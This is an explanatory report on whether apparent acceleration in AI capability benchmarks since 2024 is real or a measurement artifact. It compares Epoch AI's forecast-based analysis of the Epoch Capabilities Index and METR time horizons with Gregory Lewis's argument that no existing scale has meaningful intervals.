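# Measurement artifacts that can make AI progress look faster than it is

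## How AI progress is measured and what would count as a speed-up

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems scored by the number of correct answers. Many AI models can be tested on the same benchmark, so researchers can plot their scores against their release dates, and the slope of the line through the points measures how fast the models improve.

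Several of these lines have become steeper since 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% rise in the index's growth rate to April 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and models. The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October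 2026* (2026), as reported by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, was that the AECI rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before.

The models may really be improving faster, or some or all of the steepening may be a measurement artifact, meaning that it comes from how progress is measured rather than from the models themselves. The difference matters to anyone who forecasts by extending a trend line. It also matters to people watching for AI systems to begin speeding up AI research, since a bend in a capability score is one of the signs they look for.

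### Fast, exponential and accelerating

People often conflate the claims that AI progress is fast, that it is exponential, and that it is accelerating, but each needs its own evidence. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, makes all three claims about METR's data, one after another.

"Fast" describes how much something changes over a given period. The best models of 2023 could complete software tasks that take people a few minutes, and by early 2026 the best could complete tasks of eight hours or more. Most people would call that fast, whatever the shape of the curve in between. "Exponential" describes a curve's shape and means that the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. A bank balance at 1% interest grows exponentially but slowly. "Accelerating" means that the rate of progress is rising, which depends on the quantity whose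 rate of change is being measured.

If the length of task that AI models can handle starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, it reaches 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours after 7, 14, 21 and 28 months. The successive gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, so the line on a chart with plain hours on its vertical axis gets steeper and steeper. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the same points lie on a straight line, because each step is one doubling. The same data would therefore look like accelerating progress on the first chart and steady progress on the second.

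METR and Epoch AI both fit their trends to the logarithm of task length, so progress accelerates on their measure only if the doubling time shortens. This is a much stronger claim than exponential growth. The explainer's third claim is of this stronger kind because it rests on the doubling time falling from around seven months to around 3.5 months during 2024.

Using a logarithmic axis is still a choice. Rescaling the axis can straighten any curve that only rises, including one with a shrinking doubling time. An interval scale, on which equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured, would settle the matter. The Celsius scale is one, but Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is.

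### Benchmark scores, ability and saturation

A raw benchmark score is a particularly bad scale for judging acceleration because it has a floor and a ceiling. If two models both score 0%, or both score 100%, the score doesn't show how much better one is than the other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, describes scores as following an S-curve between these limits. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, which tends to happen within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

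Psychologists met the same problem with human exams, and their answer was item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of successes and failures. The version that matters here is

p = σ(a(θ − b))

where p is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the question's difficulty, in the same units as ability. The number a is the question's discrimination: the larger it is, the more sharply the question separates models just above its difficulty from models just below. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and it equals one half at x = 0. A model whose ability exactly matches the difficulty thus has an even chance. The same formula also serves for a whole benchmark, with p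 as the score.

In this example, the best model's ability rises by exactly one unit a year, and the benchmark has a = 1 and b = 4.

| Year | Ability θ | Score | Gain over the year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2% | |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 3 points |
| 2 | 2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 3 | 3 | 27% | 15 points |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 23 points |
| 5 | 5 | 73% | 23 points |
| 6 | 6 | 88% | 15 points |
| 7 | 7 | 95% | 7 points |
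| 8 | 8 | 98% | 3 points |

Someone who followed only the scores would report a dramatic speed-up in the first four years, when the yearly gain grew about eightfold, and a plateau in the last three, even though ability grew by the same amount every year. Scores exaggerate the trend when a benchmark is new and hide it when the benchmark is old, because the direction of the error depends only on where the models are on the curve.

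If a and b are known, inverting the formula undoes the distortion. The logarithm of p/(1 − p) equals a(θ − b), and for the scores in the table it rises in a straight line from −4 to 4, in steps of 1. This works badly for scores near 0% or 100%. On a benchmark of 100 questions, 95% and 98% differ by three questions, and luck alone can move a score by that much.

The discrimination, *a*, determines how long a benchmark stays useful. Ability has to rise by about 5.9/*a* units for a score to go from 5% to 95%, which takes roughly six years in the example and would take two if *a* were 3. Test designers can widen the range by mixing easy and hard questions, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that, with the same number of questions, this leaves fewer at each level of ability and makes the measurements there noisier.

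### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues apply the formula to average scores on whole benchmarks. Every model gets one ability number, every benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and a fitting procedure looks for the numbers whose predicted scores lie closest to the real ones. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with models that took several benchmarks linking the easy ones to the hard ones; Epoch AI now lists 41 benchmarks in the index. The fit leaves the units open. Double every ability and every difficulty, halve every slope, and each predicted score stays the same. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, of August 2025, at 150. A rise of so many points a year means nothing by itself, as Epoch AI notes, but a change in the yearly rise does mean something, because the ratio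 of two slopes is the same in any units. (It is the same as long as the new scale only stretches or shifts the old one. A scale that bends would change the ratio, and this is where the dispute over interval scales bites.)

Trend lines on the index usually run through the frontier, the best result any model has achieved up to a given date. The frontier never falls, and it rises in uneven steps. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since.

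### The time horizon

METR's measure has a more tangible unit. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It is not the time for which the model itself works, which is usually much shorter. Kwa and colleagues timed people on most of the tasks, had AI models attempt them all, and fitted for each model the curve

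p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time. The formula has the same form as the item response formula, with log h in place of ability and log t in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by how long skilled people take, whereas the ECI infers it from the models' results.

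Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 1 (using natural logarithms). On the same curve, the model would have roughly a 20% chance of succeeding at a four-hour task.

If the frontier horizon has a doubling time of d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. When the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6, the yearly factor triples, from about 3.3 to about 10, but the slope on a logarithmic chart rises by a factor of 7/3.6, a little under two. Quoting the yearly factor therefore makes the speed-up sound larger. The post *METR Time Horizons* uses the slope to describe a nearly identical change, calling it "twice as fast in log space". The slope is more useful for forecasting. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks of a working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours,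 takes 7.4 doublings, or about 52 months at the old pace and 27 at the new one.

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on the index and as an exponential curve when the time horizon is plotted in hours.

### Finding a change of slope and correcting for distortions

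Ho and colleagues test for a speed-up by fitting two joined straight lines to the frontier and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. They estimate the breakpoint, the date at which the slope may change, as part of the fit. A ratio of one means steady progress. On the late-2025 data, the breakpoint fell in April 2024 and the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. But on simulated data with no speed-up, the test detected one 38% of the time on average. Ho and colleagues advise treating a detection as a reason to investigate.

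Many measurement errors cannot produce such a bend. Suppose true ability grows at a constant 10 points a year. An error that adds five points to every model's score shifts the line but doesn't change its slope. If the error instead grows by five points every year, the measured slope is 15 both before and after any date, so the ratio is still one. An error creates a false speed-up only if it begins to grow, or begins to grow faster, around the breakpoint. For example, if the error starts growing by five points a year at the breakpoint, the measured slope rises from 10 to 15, a ratio of 1.5. A steadily growing error can even hide part of a real speed-up. If the true slope rose from 10 to 20, an error growing by five points a year throughout would make the measured slope rise from 15 to 25, reducing the ratio from 2 to 1.67.

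The time horizon illustrates the harmless case, since multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. Horizons are roughly five times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%, but Kwa and colleagues got doubling times of 213 and 212 days, respectively. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings in several ways. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

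Other distortions could bend the line:

- Benchmarks fill up and harder ones replace them, so a long trend depends on how statisticians join the old to the new.
- A scale may be stretched at its upper end, so that the same gain in ability earns recent models more points than it earned earlier ones.
- The slope can shift with the choice of tasks: when METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228, the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131, for a mostly overlapping set of models.
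- Analysts choose which models to count and where to start the line, and a busier release calendar can by itself look like faster progress.
- Experts asked about the pace may be reporting how striking recent releases felt.
- Developers train hardest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, chiefly mathematics and programming, and the longest-running measures lean towards the same tasks.

Correcting a distortion means measuring again without it and checking whether the change in slope remains. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for the timing of model releases. It filled in the days between record-setting models with interpolated values, so that a year with many such models would count no more than a year with few, and its broad conclusions held. A correction can also make the change in slope larger, if the old measure was close to its ceiling and had been understating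 gains.

There are three competing views of the recent trend. Epoch AI finds that progress really has sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and links this to reasoning models. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), to work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis argues that the available scales can only rank models, and that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon may be an artifact the two share. *METR Time Horizons* accepts that progress is now faster but predicts that the slower pace will return once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of developers' computing power and can no longer grow so much faster than the other uses.

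## The view that progress really has sped up

Epoch AI makes its fullest case for a real speed-up in its April 2026 study of four capability measures. A chart that gets steeper towards the right is weak evidence by itself, because a flexible enough curve will show a bend when fitted to almost any short, noisy series. Epoch AI therefore compared forecasts that assumed a constant pace with forecasts that allowed for a change. If the pace really changed, the constant-pace forecasts should have predicted later models less accurately.

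### Four measures and eight curves

Two of the measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from models' answers to individual questions on tests ranging from MATH Level 5 (difficult school-competition problems) to FrontierMath (problems up to research level). Epoch AI combined the tests by applying the item response formula to each question, and used the same two reference points as for the ECI.

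The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. A model can earn some points by guessing, and a perfect score is unattainable on some problems, so Epoch AI rescaled the results first. For instance, if guessing earned 20% and the ceiling were 90%, a raw score of 55%, halfway between the two, would count as 50%.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

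| Curve | Form | Pace of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with a single bend | Constant, or constant on each side of one date |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but by less and less |
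| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rises without limit as t approaches t₀ |

If the analysts had compared the straight line only with a line that bends once, the bent line would have fit a gradual speed-up better, and they would have reported a sudden change on a particular date. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own breakpoint test, since real accelerations may be more continuous. Epoch AI's wider set of curves was still better suited to detecting a speed-up than a slowdown. Several were constrained to bend only upwards, so a slowdown could have shown up mainly through the reasoning split or the piecewise line.

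### Judging the curves by their forecasts

How closely a curve fits past data is a poor guide to whether the pace changed. A straight line is a quadratic whose squared term is zero, so the best quadratic always fits the past at least as well as the best line, even when nothing has sped up. Expanding-window cross-validation removes this advantage. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted the curves to data up to June 2024, measured how far their predictions fell from the scores of later models, then extended the window by one observation and repeated the process. A curve that fitted noise in the early data would tend to predict the later scores poorly.

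The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead, which is a compromise. If two lines differ in slope by eight points a year, their predictions are less than one point apart after a month. That gap is too small to distinguish from noise, because the 90% intervals around recent frontier models' ECI scores usually extend two or three points either way. After six months the gap is four points. A year would give a wider gap but, with such a short record, leave fewer later models to check against. Epoch AI also chose the six months in advance, so it could not pick a horizon that suited a favoured curve after seeing the errors.

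The answer might also depend on which models count. The first version of the data kept only the models on the frontier, as Epoch AI and METR usually do. But a developer that releases many variants has more chances to set a record by luck, so a second version kept only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third version gave the frontier a value for every day, carrying each record forward until a new model broke it, so that months with many releases and months with few had equal weight.

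Carrying records forward can itself make progress look faster when releases become more frequent. Suppose developers' best systems improve steadily by 10 points a year. The public frontier would trail them by an average of five points with yearly releases and less than half a point with monthly ones. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would therefore raise the frontier by more than four points, even though the underlying pace had not changed. The fourth version of the data removes this effect by interpolating between records.

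Epoch AI also checked whether the ranking of the curves depended on a few models. It dropped one observation at a time (or, in the daily versions, a continuous block of a tenth of the data) and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns. Epoch AI calls this technique approximate, and it is not a formal statistical test.

### Three measures that sped up and one that did not

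Epoch AI found strong evidence against a single constant pace of progress since 2023 on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across the three, the best fit used separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was roughly two to three times as steep. The broad result held in all four versions of the data.

The label "reasoning model" is imprecise because it covers several changes that developers made within a few months of each other. They gave models more computing power for each answer, used reinforcement learning more heavily in the later stages of training, and had models write out their reasoning. Splitting models by this label cannot separate the effects of these changes. The split also has an advantage over the other curves, because Epoch AI chose the two groups knowing what had happened. Cross-validation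 tests whether the slopes carry forward, but a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known to draw this distinction.

On each measure, several other upward-bending curves also did well, and Epoch AI says it cannot pin down a precise growth rate. The curves are similar over the past data, but their forecasts differ widely. On the reasoning split, progress since late 2024 has been faster but steady. On the exponential, it is still speeding up, and the hyperbolic curve goes to infinity on a fixed date. The data provide much stronger evidence against a constant pace since 2023 than for any one of these curves.

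Unlike on the other measures, a single straight line best predicted progress on WeirdML V2. One of Epoch AI's two explanations is that the benchmark is unusually restrictive. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. If that is the reason, the speed-up on the other measures is real but narrower than a rise in general ability.

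The second explanation is a shortage of early data. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to establish the earlier pace with any confidence. The shortage also affects the cross-validation. Its first window for WeirdML V2 ended in January 2025, four months after OpenAI launched the first reasoning models, so it tested no WeirdML V2 forecast made before the change. The first windows for the time horizon and the ECI ended before that launch, in January and June 2024.

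Saturation is a less likely reason. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. At an ECI of 158, roughly the frontier in March 2026, the formula gives an expected WeirdML score of about 73%, well below the ceiling. In the middle of the range, one ECI point corresponds to about two percentage points on WeirdML. If WeirdML scores had followed the index, an increase from 6 to 14 ECI points a year would have raised their growth from about 12 to 28 percentage points a year. A change that large would be easy to see if the early record were longer.

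### Why estimates of the same speed-up differ

The 90% figure for the ECI comes from an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which fitted two joined lines to 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85 with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better than the straight one in 90% of the samples on one standard criterion for comparing statistical models, and in about 80% on another that penalises extra parameters more heavily. On METR's time horizon, the same analysis found a 40% faster trend from October 2024. A change of that size would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

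In September 2026 Epoch AI refitted the ECI with separate trend lines, which rose 14 points a year for frontier reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones, a ratio of about 2.2. Estimates of the speedup therefore range from a factor of 1.4 to more than 2, depending on the measure and the method.

Part of the difference comes from where the old trend starts. The earlier analysis included models from before 2023, and scores from that period rose quickly but are very uncertain. The refit starts with GPT-4, in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's long lead, scored only 0.3 points higher, so starting with GPT-4 makes the old pace look slow and the speed-up large. Epoch AI reports, however, that leaving out the pre-2023 models does not substantially change its conclusions. The time-horizon data behind the 40% figure go back even further, to GPT-2 in 2019.

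The treatment of the jump also affects the estimated date of the speed-up. The earlier analysis fitted joined lines, which cannot jump, and this can make the bend appear too early. Its 90% interval for the breakpoint ends on 19 August 2024, before OpenAI launched the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, the supposed cause of the speed-up, on 12 September. In the September refit, the reasoning line starts about 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, nearly nine months of progress at the old pace. The reasoning line is also steeper by about 7.8 points a year, so the two lines, extended backwards, meet 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A fit that has to connect the two trends will tend to place the bend between that crossing and the actual jump, and the earlier analysis's estimate of April 2024 is in that range.

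This may not be the full explanation, because non-reasoning models also seem to have improved faster in 2024. Their best score rose by 0.3 points in the first year, then by 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A straight line of 6 points a year averages a nearly flat year with a fast one. The difference between the two years could be partly noise, since the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from about 121 to 130. Still, it fits the possibility that something other than the reasoning step, such as better training methods in general, had already sped up progress.

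The refit also implied a frontier score of about 168 in early November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, five points above the previous record. That score is at the top of the interval and would fit a further speed-up of the kind METR reported at Anthropic. Epoch AI describes it as "just one data point". Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates the index, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

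### What agreement between the measures is worth

Any one of these measures could show a speed-up for reasons unrelated to the models' abilities. The case for a real speed-up is stronger because three measures show one at about the same time. If each had the 38% false-alarm rate that Ho and colleagues found for their breakpoint test, and their errors were independent, all three would falsely show a speed-up about 5% of the time (0.38³ ≈ 0.055). If all three shared the same error, the chance would still be 38%, and the second and third measures would add no evidence.

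The real measures are somewhere between these extremes. They share data. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons, WeirdML V2, MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the mock competition papers from the mathematics index among the ECI's current components. The measures also cover many of the same models. If developers had begun around 2024 to tune their models harder to popular benchmarks, several measures could have shown a speed-up at the same time. Epoch AI accepts that such tuning can make the ECI overestimate some models. It also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards to limit a related problem, that of developers reporting only their best results.

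METR's time horizon relies on human timings, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the mathematics index do not. According to a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, to get a higher ECI a model must make progress on several benchmarks that other models find hard, whereas to get a longer time horizon it must succeed more consistently at longer coding tasks. An error in METR's human timings would have little effect on the mathematics index, and an error in joining two mathematics tests would not change the time horizon.

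Agreement between the measures is also weak evidence about kinds of work that none of them covers well. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that show a speed-up lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers train hardest. It would like to add other domains, but few benchmarks span enough generations of models. The leading models can still fall short elsewhere. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. This result shows how capable the models are, not how fast they are improving, so it is compatible with a speed-up.

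Epoch AI also treats the ECI as an interval scale, saying that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If the index were stretched at the top, the other measures would be independent evidence of a speed-up only if their scales were not stretched in the same way. Lewis disputes this condition, arguing that the measures share an artifact.

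## The view that no existing scale can show a speed-up

Showing that progress sped up requires comparing how much models improved in one period with how much they improved in the next. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that existing measures can show which of two models is better, but not which of two gains is larger. If so, the three measures that Epoch AI found to have sped up did rise faster, but that doesn't establish whether AI capability itself sped up, held steady, or slowed down.

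### Order, intervals and ratios

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which records only order. The runner in second place beat the runner in third, but the margin could have been a stride or a minute. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also gives differences a fixed meaning. A ratio scale adds a true zero, and "twice as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A claim of acceleration requires differences with a fixed meaning, but not a true zero.

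If the intervals between scores have no meaning, the pace of progress depends on the scale used to plot them. Suppose three models released a year apart score 1, 2 and 4. The gains are 1 and 2, so the pace doubled. The logarithms of the scores are 0, 0.69 and 1.39, so the pace was steady. The negative reciprocals are −1, −0.5 and −0.25, so the pace halved. All three versions put the models in the same order, and if the scores convey only order, no version is more correct than the others.

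Lewis argues that a score supports a claim about capability only if the score tracks what the test measures and what the test measures tracks what people care about. Both conditions are easy to meet for sprinters, since someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. A stopwatch also measures a footballer's running speed on a ratio scale, but the second condition fails because a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. These links can be loose if the scores are only used for ranking, but they have to be almost exact if the scores are used to compare gains.

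### Raw scores and Elo ratings

Raw benchmark scores fail this standard even in the middle of their range. If designers choose many tasks of similar difficulty, scores jump when models reach that level. On a test of 300 problems, a gain of 20 percentage points could come from a broad improvement or from one new technique that solves 60 related problems. It is also unclear how much a one-point gain matters. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it is right almost every time, with a system for making scientific breakthroughs, which would be transformative even if it seldom succeeded.

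Elo ratings, which come from chess, look more promising. Leaving draws aside, the chance that player A beats player B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Only the difference matters, so a lead of 100 points means about a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. The same method works for AI models if each benchmark question counts as an opponent. Elo ratings therefore do have real intervals, and Lewis grants this, but they are intervals of winning odds. Being good at chess is nearly the same thing as winning chess games. Being good at mathematics is not so nearly the same thing as beating another model on a mathematics test.

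The odds of winning also depend on how much luck the contest involves. Replacing a noisy test with one that separates models twice as sharply would turn a 100-point lead into a 200-point lead and raise the better model's chance of winning from 64% to 76%, even though neither model had changed. If each test in a series were less noisy than the last, the rating gaps between successive models would widen, which would look like acceleration.

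### Where the index gets its intervals

The ECI uses almost the same equation as Elo, with an extra slope for each benchmark. The equation's logistic curve converts scores into distances. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 88% is two units above it. The step from 50% to 88% is twice as long as the step from 27% to 50%, but only 1.65 times as long in percentage points.

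Ho and colleagues tried such a line, cut off at 0% and 100%, in place of the S-curve. It explained 86.8% of the variation in the scores, against 86.4% for the S-curve, so the two fit the data about equally well. The choice between them matters less because the index draws on dozens of benchmarks, and most levels of ability fall in the middle of some benchmark's range, where the line and the S-curve nearly coincide. Lewis expects the index's broad shape to stay the same under any reasonable choice of curve.

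The more important assumption is that every benchmark follows the *same* curve, apart from being shifted and stretched. To see what it does, take the index's ability θ and define a new scale φ = e^θ. The formula for a score becomes

p = φ^a / (φ^a + e^(ab))

and every predicted score is exactly what it was before. Abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the old scale are about 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55 on the new one, so steady progress now looks explosive. The benchmarks' curves have become lopsided and are no longer all shifted and stretched copies of one another. Nothing else in the scores counts against the new scale.

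Any increasing function would work in place of the exponential. Someone could count each ECI point above the frontier of April 2024 as 0.54 of a point, which would cancel the speed-up that Epoch AI dated to that month. The fit would be as good as before if each benchmark's curve could change shape to match. Mokken scaling, an approach from psychology, gives each question its own rising curve and recovers the order of the test-takers but not the distances between them.

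If dozens of unrelated tests really did follow one curve on a particular scale, that scale's intervals would reflect a fact about the tests rather than a convention. But the evidence that they do is thin. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should share a curve. He observes that some benchmarks look more S-shaped than others, but says the data are too sparse and noisy to settle the matter. Ho and colleagues report that, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index's predictions explain 81% of the variation on average. That is a good fit, but the remaining variation could easily hide small differences in shape between benchmarks.

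The varying slopes create another difficulty. If every benchmark had the same slope, one more unit of ability would multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on all of them, as in Elo. But WeirdML has a much shallower slope than ARC-AGI, so one ECI point multiplies the odds by about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.24 on ARC-AGI. Restricting the index to benchmarks with equal slopes would fix this. Lewis replies that the result would be a real interval scale, but it would measure the wrong thing, which is answering benchmark questions correctly.

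Using two models to fix the scale doesn't settle whether progress sped up either. Both models came out after April 2024, and two fixed points don't determine the spacing elsewhere on the scale. A reader of Lewis's essay compares this to temperature, where two kinds of thermometer can be made to agree at 0°C and 100°C but still disagree in between. Physicists eventually found a theory that picked out one temperature scale, but nobody has yet found one that does this for AI capability.

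People's impressions of AI models don't clearly support Epoch AI's claim that, in theory, equal steps on the index should be equally impressive. In a version of the index that went back before 2023, Ho and colleagues found a gap of about 0.6 units between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about 1.0 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump feel smaller, or that the sparse early data are unreliable. On Lewis's view, this mismatch needs no explanation, because the sizes of the gaps come from the assumptions of the model behind the index.

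### One picture on two axes

Lewis argues that the fairly straight line of the ECI and the upward sweep of METR's time horizon in hours are essentially one picture with different vertical axes, and Ho and colleagues have the evidence. They matched the index to the horizons of models that had both, and found

h = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is ability in the paper's original units and h is the horizon. The fit explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, against a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

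Under this formula, each extra 0.19 units of ability doubles the horizon. The index's slopes before and after its April 2024 breakpoint therefore correspond to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months. METR's data had pointed to nearly the same speed-up, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four.

Lewis also offers a reason why the horizon should grow exponentially when test scores grow linearly. The time a person needs for a task seems to rise exponentially with how hard the task is for that person. Multiplying 7 by 8 takes a second, while a problem somewhat beyond one's training can take weeks. If so, the steep curve on a chart in hours comes from how long people take to do tasks, and the logarithm of the horizon tracks ability more closely. Even if Lewis is wrong about this, treating hours as ability has odd consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its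 successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. That 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The speed-up also appears on the logarithmic scale, so the argument doesn't remove it. But the argument does make the charts' agreement weaker evidence for the speed-up, because two charts of the same quantity will both show a bend whether it comes from the models or from the measurements.

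### Benchmarks that develop with the models

A measure is endogenous when the thing it measures helps shape it. AI benchmarks are endogenous to some degree because designers want to tell current and near-future models apart.

Lewis introduces the problem with a deliberately bad scale, a model's rank among all models released so far. Suppose every other developer gives up, and Anthropic has a far stronger model ready for release on 1 January 2027. If Anthropic releases only that model, the top rank rises by one and progress seems to have stalled. If it instead releases a hundred small upgrades, ending with the same model, the top rank rises by a hundred and progress seems to have sped up enormously.

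This example is a stronger objection to ranks than to the ECI, because a model's ECI depends on its benchmark scores, which a hundred intermediate releases would not change. Lewis points out that the index and the rank have a correlation of about 0.97, but that would also happen if releases had been spread fairly evenly over the range of ability. The speed-up also remained after Epoch AI corrected for the timing of releases.

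Lewis's stronger argument is about what the benchmarks test. From 2024 onwards, designers produced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began releasing models trained for those skills. A general index is a weighted mixture of skills, so if the mixture tilts towards what new models do best, they rise faster on the index than they would have on the old mixture. Ho and colleagues describe one way this can happen. Their method treats each benchmark as a unit, so splitting one arbitrarily into two similar halves would double its weight. Adding several benchmarks that test similar reasoning skills would have much the same effect.

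The mix of tasks in an index does seem to matter. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Anthropic's Mythos model on trend on Epoch AI's index, while on Anthropic's own version of the index it looked like about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding tasks and more agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself.

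As evidence for the tilt in 2024, Lewis compared the slopes of older and newer benchmarks in Epoch AI's data. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, or about twice as steep without the small penalty that Epoch AI's fitting procedure puts on large values. A tilt would produce this pattern, because tests of reasoning separate reasoning models sharply. But the pattern would also appear if the new benchmarks simply separated models more sharply, and the index would then allow for the steeper slopes and still measure ability correctly. Lewis acknowledges this and calls the evidence far from conclusive.

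METR's task set may also combine two different kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are single software actions, and most of the others are longer projects. A project needs many actions to go right in a row, which magnifies small differences in reliability. A model that gets each action right 90% of the time completes a ten-step project 35% of the time, and at 95% it completes 60%. Steady improvement on single actions would therefore produce faster gains once models reached the projects. Lewis finds that the share of METR's tasks that models complete does begin to rise faster at around 25%, close to where the projects begin. Fitting one curve to both kinds of task also produces odd results. Editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed lowers its horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

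On this account, the trends in the ECI and the time horizon both steepened in 2024 because both measures had switched to reasoning tests just as reasoning models arrived. Lewis applies the same explanation to the other two measures in Epoch AI's study. The mathematics index includes one older test with a shallower slope, and the index's trend appears to have steepened slightly less than the ECI's. WeirdML is a single benchmark, with no changeover between tests, and its trend did not steepen.

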